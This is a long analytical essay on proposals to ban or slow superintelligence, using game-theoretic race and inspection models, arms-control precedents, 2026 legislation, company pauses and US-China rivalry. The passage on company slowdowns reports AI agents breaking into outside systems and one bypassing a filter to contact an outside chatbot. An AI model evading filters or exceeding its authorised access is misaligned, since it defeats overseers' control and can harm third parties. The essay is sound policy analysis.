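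Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would give up particular designs, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and keep the rest of the field. One design he liked would make each tiny machine get its instructions from a secure central computer, so that it could not reproduce without permission. He also wanted regulators and police surveillance.

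He cited computer viruses as encouragement. By his estimate, they did damage worth less than a tenth of 1% of the benefits of computer networks, because people had built up defences over the years. He conceded that viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought a deadlier threat would provoke a stronger defence. The comparison is weak for a threat that might do irreversible harm the first time, because the defences against viruses grew through repeated attacks.

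Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes his example of the car. After decades of using cars, people still can't agree whether they have been good for society, yet Joy wanted such judgements made in advance. Joy could reply that people can keep arguing about a mistake they survive, but not about one that causes human extinction.

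The philosopher Max More attacked the idea of enforcing relinquishment in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He called relinquishment a utopian fantasy and said that enforcing it by coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia".

The nuclear record is less one-sided than More suggested. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 2026 there were nine. Treaties, inspections and alliances did not stop the spread but probably slowed it a great deal.

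### The ban as a game

A simple game illustrates Vinge and Joy's disagreement. Suppose two countries have agreed to ban superintelligence, and each must secretly decide whether to keep the ban or cheat. The scores are invented, and Country A's comes first in each box.

| | B keeps the ban | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the ban** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **A cheats** | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is the situation Vinge described, and it has the same problem as the example of Cade's machine governments. Each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 3, although both would get 6 if neither cheated.

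#### Fear of the machine

Now suppose that building the machine carries some risk that people lose control of it, whether one country builds it or both do. If people lose control, each country scores −10, whatever it would otherwise have scored. If the risk is 30%, the average scores become these.

| | B keeps the ban | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the ban** | 6, 6 | −3, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, −3 | −0.9, −0.9 |

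If B keeps the ban, A should now keep it too, because 6 is better than 4. With these numbers, this holds whenever the risk is above 20%. But if A expects B to cheat, A should still cheat, because losing 0.9 is better than losing 3. A should therefore keep the ban only if it thinks B is at least 51% likely to do the same.

Vinge was therefore right that fear alone is not enough to make a ban hold, but wrong to conclude that it changes nothing. In the second table, a country that breaks the ban does so to protect itself against a rival it doesn't trust, rather than to gain an advantage, and inspection can help reduce that distrust.

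#### Detection

The first table, which assumes no risk of losing control, changes if inspectors have some chance of catching a cheat in time. A country that is caught loses its advantage, is penalized and ends up with 1 point, while the country that kept the ban still gets 6. If the chance of being caught is c, cheating against an honest rival is worth an average of 10(1 − c) + c points, or 10 − 9c. When c is above about 44%, this is less than 6, so keeping the ban is the better choice.

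Good enough inspection even protects a country whose rival cheats. Suppose c is 60%.

- If A keeps the ban, it gets 6 points when inspectors catch B and nothing when they don't, which averages 3.6.
- If A cheats as well, there is a 16% chance that both escape (3 points), a 24% chance that only A escapes (10 points), a 24% chance that only B does (0 points) and a 36% chance that inspectors catch both (1 point). This averages 3.24.

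Country A should then keep the ban whatever it expects B to do, which fear alone could not achieve.

The result depends on how much a country would gain by cheating. If secretly building the machine is worth 50 points instead of 10, inspectors must catch about 90% of cheats to make compliance the better choice. A moderate chance of being caught will not deter a country that thinks superintelligence would give it mastery of the world. Timing also matters, because finding the machine after it works may be too late.

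One recent proposal is meant to make cheating physically harder. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 paper by more than two dozen researchers, who want chip makers to stop producing chips that can train new AI models. For perhaps ten years, factories would instead make chips that can only run existing models. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. Governments would also have to deal with the training chips already in data centres.

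### Asilomar and the Biological Weapons Convention

Supporters of a pause on AI often cite a pause in genetic engineering. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined the genes of different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

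The conditions for a pause were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money and the researchers knew one another. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so a scientist who waited lost little except perhaps the credit for a discovery. The pause was also short and covered only some experiments. In game terms, a cheat had little to gain and colleagues would probably have noticed. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop without a law, but it is weak evidence of what companies with billions of dollars at stake would do. The pause also fits Kurzweil's narrow kind of relinquishment better than Joy's broad kind.

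The Biological Weapons Convention is the better test of an international ban, and sceptics have the stronger case there. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty, but at about the same time it began to expand its secret weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

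Ken Alibek, a former senior scientist in the Soviet programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed the American announcement and had assumed that the United States was hiding its own programme. This matches the second table, in which a country cheats because it expects the other to cheat. Joy called the unilateral American step "a shining example", but it had not persuaded the Soviet Union, America's main rival.

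The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors. When Joy was writing, diplomats were negotiating an inspection system for it, and he wanted a similar system on a much larger scale. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, the talks collapsed, and the treaty's inspection system was never created.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors. They confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The treaty's own investigators also found that Syria used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013. Inspection has made cheating rarer and more visible without ending it. That would not be good enough for superintelligence if a single successful violation would be a disaster.

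### Bans that governments have passed or proposed

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI, including scoring people for their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, building face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break these rules can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide sales, whichever is higher. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that a further law would add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December.

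These rules show that governments can forbid profitable uses of AI. But they barely test Vinge's argument, because a company can obey them all and still build the most powerful system in the world. The Act also exempts military uses, where he would have expected competition to be strongest.

Bans on superintelligence itself remain proposals. The public statement of October 2025, signed by both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, called for one. A year later, Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain. The American bill would make the ban permanent and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

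Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the House bill's terms.

- It would ban AI that surpasses people across most fields of thought, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.
- It would pause work on advanced systems, defined at first by the same amount of computing that triggers Europe's extra rules, until the new department had its staff and safety rules in place.
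- During the pause, nobody could train or modify such systems or put unreleased ones into use.
- People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Both versions went to committees and neither has become law. Their prospects depend mainly on President Trump. His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for new models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes American legislation as largely stalled. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

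Trump's objection is the same as Vinge's. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might close the gap. An American law could not stop a Chinese laboratory, so the objection has force against a ban in one country. It has less force against a ban that both countries adopt and check. Neither government has proposed such a ban, although they have agreed to talk about AI.

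### Enforcing a ban by force

In an open letter in March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, within months.

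Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* magazine later that month, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under an international agreement, countries would track every advanced chip sold. He wrote that they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built one. He accepted that this carried some risk of nuclear war but thought large training runs were more dangerous.

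Critics objected that such a policy risks the kind of war that a ban is supposed to prevent. An airstrike on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would be the kind of preventive attack that Karl Mueller considers the most likely route to a war over AI. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that a clear threat would rarely have to be carried out, and that states already back other treaties with the possibility of force. Yudkowsky proposed action by governments under an agreement and rejected violence by individuals.

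The effect of the threat depends largely on what the threatened country believes. If it also thinks the machine would probably kill everyone, it has little reason to build one, and the threat is needed only to reassure other countries. If it thinks the machine is safe and valuable, it will see the threat as an attempt to keep it weak and may defend its data centres as it would its territory. War is therefore most likely in the second case, which is the one for which Yudkowsky wanted the threat.

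Joy's essay gives an older example of the problem in the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to put nuclear technology under an international agency. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Joy quotes, suggested that the American negotiator doomed the plan by insisting on sanctions against violators, though Rhodes thought Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The penalties that countries may need in order to trust a ban can also keep them from joining it.

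### Companies that slowed down by themselves

If governments won't act, companies could still choose to hold back. The AI company Anthropic once promised to stop developing its systems if its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and that its new policy would not require a pause unless the company had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy follows the same reasoning as Vinge, who argued that if some held back, others would get the technology first.

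OpenAI stopped some work that year after its own agents broke into outside systems. Axios reported in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent in training bypassed a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. These steps delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money, which no one would expect from a strict reading of Vinge. But OpenAI took them after accidents and presented them as temporary.

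#### Amodei's middle position

The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the whole industry to slow down. He thought that not building AI would hand it to authoritarian powers or deprive people of its benefits, and that building it too fast was reckless. He said "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well (quoted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express).

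Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he acknowledged how hard it would be to check whether those governments complied.

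Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Governments were less welcoming. Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

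On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and does not ban anything or limit how fast companies may go. Amodei welcomed it but, according to InfoCom, warned that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. The first table shows the same problem among countries.

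He therefore asked for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing, resident evaluators, a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, and a rule that abilities may not get too far ahead of safeguards. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". This accepts Vinge's premise about rivals but not his conclusion that restraint is pointless. A leader can slow down by as much as its lead without falling behind. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could delay by up to nine months in total. This is why Amodei also wants to block the sale of advanced chips to China.

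Anthropic has adopted some of this without waiting for a law. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Punto Informatico reports that six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, have worked inside the company since mid-October. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research to improve later ones. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

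Suppose a new model appears every 120 days because each one helps to build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a 90-day wait by up to 75%. The effect would be smaller if researchers kept working with older models during the wait.

#### Why critics were unconvinced

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) collected the objections. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thought that even the longer waits would let progress accelerate dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can yet reliably test how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one at a time could legitimize risky work.

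Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the proposals but distrusted the company. He said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. His test is whether Anthropic backs a strong bill in 2027, which is fair because companies often favour a law in general but oppose its details.

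Anthropic went public in November and released new versions of its leading models the same month. So far, its restraint has meant starting the next model later while selling the current ones.

Some people in the industry now question Vinge's main assumption. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned in November that "superintelligence is arriving". He also urged the industry to rethink the belief that it is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely. In September, several leaders at the United Nations called for restraint. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their words on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but said the situation required practical solutions.

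### The verdicts

People often draw three claims from Vinge's argument, and the record is different for each.

The first prediction is that no government will pass a general ban. This goes slightly beyond Vinge, who argued that a ban would fail if one passed and expected frightened governments to continue development. By December 2026 no country had banned the development of superintelligence. The implied deadline is 2030, the end of the period in which Vinge expected the Singularity, so the prediction is still open. The Sanders bill has not passed, but its existence makes the prediction look weaker than it did in 2022, when there was no such bill.

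The second forecast is that somebody will evade a ban, which can't be tested until there is one. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a large country can cheat for many years when nobody inspects it. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because the data centres that train AI are much easier to find than a laboratory growing bacteria.

The third prediction, that companies will not stop by themselves, has been partly fulfilled. None of the leading companies has stopped trying to build more powerful AI, and Anthropic dropped its pledge for the reason Vinge would have given. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed work at some disadvantage to themselves, so competition has not prevented all restraint.

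Vinge's deadline for superhuman intelligence has also not yet passed. His abstract predicted the means to create it "within thirty years", a period that ended in March 2023, but in the text he gave a range of 2005 to 2030 specifically to avoid ambiguity.

Joy's claim that companies more than armies would drive the work has proved true of AI. His claim that AI could be misused without large facilities has held up less well, at least for building the most advanced systems, though anyone can run the smaller models that companies give away. His main argument was a warning, and people did not take the action he called for. The disaster he feared has not happened, but he thought intelligent robots would become possible only by about 2030, so it is too early to judge that warning.

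No government has tried a broad ban, so Kurzweil's forecast that one would drive research underground is untested, as is Vinge's claim about evasion. Governments have come closer to Kurzweil's narrower kind of relinquishment. The European Union, for example, has banned particular uses of AI and left the rest of the field open.

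## Race models and the warnings of 2017 about rivalry between states

Vernor Vinge had argued that rivalry would defeat any ban on machines smarter than humans, but he did not say how strong the competitive pressure would be or what might reduce it. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of AI, took up those questions in 2009, and he and two colleagues later developed a mathematical model to study them. In September 2017, Vladimir Putin and Elon Musk drew wide public attention to rivalry over AI, and Musk linked it directly to a third world war.

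### From arms control to a model of a race

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined a dispute much like the one between Vinge and Joy. He asked how AI differs from nuclear weapons, whose spread some writers had cited as evidence that regulation would fail.

A race to build superintelligence differs from the nuclear arms race in two ways. Rivals share a reason to fear a machine that escapes control, which could encourage restraint. But the first country with a superintelligence might gain a lead that nobody could close, whereas a country with a few nuclear bombs can deter one with thousands. That could make the race more intense.

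*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the tension between speed and safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. With s as its chosen safety level, that team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

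A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much each team dislikes a rival's win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that one leads the other by Δ in capability. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower has two options.

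- It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) on average.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ.

Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. This matches the paper's result for known capabilities.

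With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind and slightly less than 0.2 by overtaking, so it stays behind. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.5, the follower would have got 0.25 by staying behind and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would have overtaken.

The formula gives the safest stable outcome, but there are worse ones that Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss. If both teams choose at the same time and the follower takes no precautions, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead. Neither team can then do better by changing only its own choice, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

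#### Why information can make the race more dangerous

The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know no team's capability, not even their own. The table uses the paper's formulas with enmity set at 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 80% |
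| Only their own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |

In all three cases modelled, adding teams makes a disaster more likely, and the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own progress nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is behind has to take more risks to win, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Sarah Kreps thought that visible progress might be safer, but she was writing about the risk of war rather than of an accident. Openness between two governments might reduce the risk of war while making an accident more likely.

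#### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the race has one winner, that everybody knows where the finish is and that every precaution slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that the model has no government to regulate the teams. They also suggested that some safety work makes a system more useful. The second objection is strong for commercial AI, since customers want products that follow instructions, but it is weaker for precautions that customers never see.

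The model predicts accidents but does not cover war, because no team in it can attack another. *AI race*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum that summarises the model, adds that a race between governments could make a war between great powers more likely. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

The argument might extend the model slightly by giving the follower the option to attack. In the worked example, peace is worth 0.2 to the follower. If the follower could wreck the leader's project for good and then build its own AI in complete safety, it would get 1 minus its losses from the attack and any retaliation. It would therefore attack if those losses were below 0.8. Against an enemy with nuclear weapons, those losses would be far higher.

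The two teams could also make a deal. If the follower promised not to race, the leader could take every precaution, which would raise the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But once the leader had slowed down, the follower could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.8 and get a payoff of almost 0.8. The follower's promise is therefore hard to believe, which is the commitment problem again.

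### September 2017

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. On 1 September, Putin told Russian pupils that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He also said that AI brought threats that were hard to predict, that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge as it shares nuclear technology. People who quote him usually leave out these remarks, so his comment on the danger of one country's dominance sounds like a statement of Russian ambition.

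On the same occasion, Putin also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had been beaten would have no choice but to surrender.

Musk responded on Twitter on 4 September, the day after North Korea tested its most powerful nuclear bomb. He thought North Korea should be low on the list of dangers to civilisation. He wrote that competition between nations for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo" (in my opinion). He named China and Russia and expected every country with strong computer science to join them soon.

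Musk ranked AI rivalry as the most likely cause of a third world war, and he could be right even if every possible cause is very unlikely. Suppose the chance of such a war this century is 10%, made up of 4% from AI rivalry, 3% from Taiwan and 3% from a war in Europe. AI rivalry would be the most likely cause, but there would be a 96% chance that it would not cause one this century.

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan had published a more careful study that July, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, at Harvard's Belfer Center. They compared AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology, and concluded that it could transform national security as much as those had. They expected it to affect military, economic and information power together. They advised the American government to keep its technological lead, but also to support peaceful uses and reduce the risk of catastrophe.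 One of their more testable suggestions was that commercial technology, such as long-range delivery drones, might let weak states and armed groups strike precisely at long distance.

### The dispute over the word "race"

Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of military technology, denied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that there was an AI arms race. She argued mainly that AI is a general technology, not a weapon. Countries can compete to build better translation software or medical tools without threatening one another, and one country can gain without another losing.

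Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies military technology, reached the same conclusion in 2021 by different reasoning. Scholars usually define an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, each reacting to the other, and military spending on AI was far too small to count as one. Scharre still feared that armies would put unreliable systems into service because they expected their enemies to do so first, and that faster machines would leave commanders less time to think. The first fear is close to the mechanism in *Racing to the Precipice*, with armies in place of research teams.

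Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge were more worried about talk of a race. In a 2018 paper they distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric, of an actual race and of somebody winning it. If officials keep saying that a rival is racing, people find it harder to argue for caution or to cooperate with researchers in the other country, and the rival may start racing in response. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a good precedent. American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles when it was well behind, and the United States built many more of its own.

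Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, arguing that there was little evidence that China was rushing to build superintelligence, and that American belief in such a rush could help to cause one. A government planning such a rush would have reasons to hide it, but that is true of any secret plan, so the lack of evidence should still count for something.

### Rivalry since 2022

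In October 2022 the United States stopped sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed slightly weaker ones for Chinese customers. President Trump has been less consistent. His administration blocked and then allowed sales of the H20 chip in 2025, and that December he agreed to sales of the stronger H200.

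The permission had little effect at first. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that not one H200 had reached the approved buyers. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's effort to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has acknowledged a drawback of the controls, saying that if the United States won't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

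In the race model, export controls extend the front-runner's lead, which allows it to be more careful, but they may also increase enmity. If the lead rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, safety stays at 0.4. If enmity rises to 1 instead, safety falls to 0.3. The controls make the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than enmity does and the front-runner spends its extra time on precautions.

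China has leverage in this dispute because it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that China then suspended the controls until November 2026, while the United States eased some of its own. Both countries have so far used trade restrictions rather than the force that the predictions of 2017 would suggest, and both have relaxed the restrictions when they became too damaging.

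The evidence from spending is mixed on Scharre's test. The Pentagon asked for about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, which is little more than 1% of American defence spending. China doesn't publish a comparable figure. Private companies spend far more, and a single gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs at least $50 billion, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* in the Hindustan Times. The race is therefore very large if one includes the companies that armies buy from, though it is still small in military budgets alone. The military share may grow. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

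Taiwan is where rivalry over AI could most easily become mixed up with a war. Its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, which gives China and the United States an extra reason to care who controls it. But the dispute began in 1949, long before those chips existed. In May 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called Taiwan the most important issue in relations with the United States, but he was talking about sovereignty (TRT World, 2026). The factories are also a poor reason to invade, because an invasion might destroy them. By December 2026 nobody had gone to war over the island.

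### AI in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, engineers on both sides have fitted drones with software that can stay on a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Human pilots still fly most of the drones. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for its analysts.

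The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the American military ran Anthropic's model Claude on Amazon's cloud service for some intelligence work.

AI has been used in all three of these wars, but none of them began because of it. Russia invaded Ukraine to control it, the war in Gaza followed the Hamas attack of October 2023, and the conflict with Iran grew out of decades of hostility and Iran's nuclear programme.

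#### The attacks on data centres

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted it deliberately, but RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike.

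The strikes started fires, and the water that put them out did further damage. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a second Bahrain site suffered damage in April, and that Amazon has run out of ways to recover data that customers there had not moved in time. American or Israeli forces also reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran in March, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

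Iran attacked the kinds of target that Karl Mueller expected in a preventive attack, but for different reasons. Fars said that Iran wanted to expose the data centres' role in supporting its enemy's armed forces and intelligence. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) likewise attributes the attacks to the centres' use by both civilians and the American military. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the attacks as part of a wider effort to cause economic pain, which also included strikes on refineries. Nobody has shown that Iran was trying to slow the development of more advanced AI, and the damaged buildings were general cloud facilities, much smaller than the campuses where companies train leading models. By Mueller's test, this was clearly not a war over AI, because it would have happened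 without an AI race.

Iran's later threats come a little closer to what he described. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that aid attacks on Iran. Ghalibaf was still objecting to what the companies do in this war, not to how powerful their systems might become.

The Iranian attacks have changed building plans in the Gulf more than they have reduced them. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects there has generally continued. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt campus, which would cost at least $250 billion at $50 billion a gigawatt. It is now revising the project and may spread the buildings across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

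### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, a year before the Iranian strikes, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed keeping the peace through threats against data centres. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that no great power would let a rival gain total dominance through AI. If one came close, the others would sabotage its project, first with secret cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. Since every country would know this, none would try to dominate. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and thought it already described relations between the superpowers.

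The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas a state relying on sabotage threatens to attack first, based on a guess about how advanced a rival's software is. It might strike too early because its spies exaggerate the rival's progress, or too late because they miss it. Mueller, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, all at RAND, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared and warned that such attacks could escalate into a major war.

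Supporters can answer that rivals will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so it is better to agree beforehand on what would provoke an attack. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Both precautions are sensible if rivals really will be tempted.

In the race model, sabotage that only slows the leader down makes disaster more likely, because it makes the race closer. If it cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.5, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. On these assumptions, the threat of sabotage makes people safer only if it persuades countries not to race at all.

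Events in the Gulf support one part of the proposal, since cheap drones put data centres out of service for more than six months. But Iran was already at war, its targets were within about 200 miles of its territory, and neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. Attacking a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be a far more serious step. If more countries spread out their data centres, as the UAE may do, sabotage will become harder and the threat of it less convincing.

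### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China began to talk about AI while competing over chips. China announced a dialogue after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The United States issued no matching statement at first, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials held the first session shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September.

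On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel through which the two countries could tell each other about AI incidents. China's statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one, calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American title does not mean that the talks are about machines that surpass people.

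The channel is a response to AI agents breaking into outside systems that summer. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who expects that a likely reason for a warning would be an agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree which are serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

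In the bargaining account, a channel like this addresses the problem of poor information, since it could stop a government from mistaking a runaway program for a deliberate attack. But a state that had attacked on purpose could also use the channel to claim an accident, so the receiver would need evidence, not just a message. The channel does nothing about the commitment problem, because telling a rival about accidents does not make a state's promise to slow down more believable.

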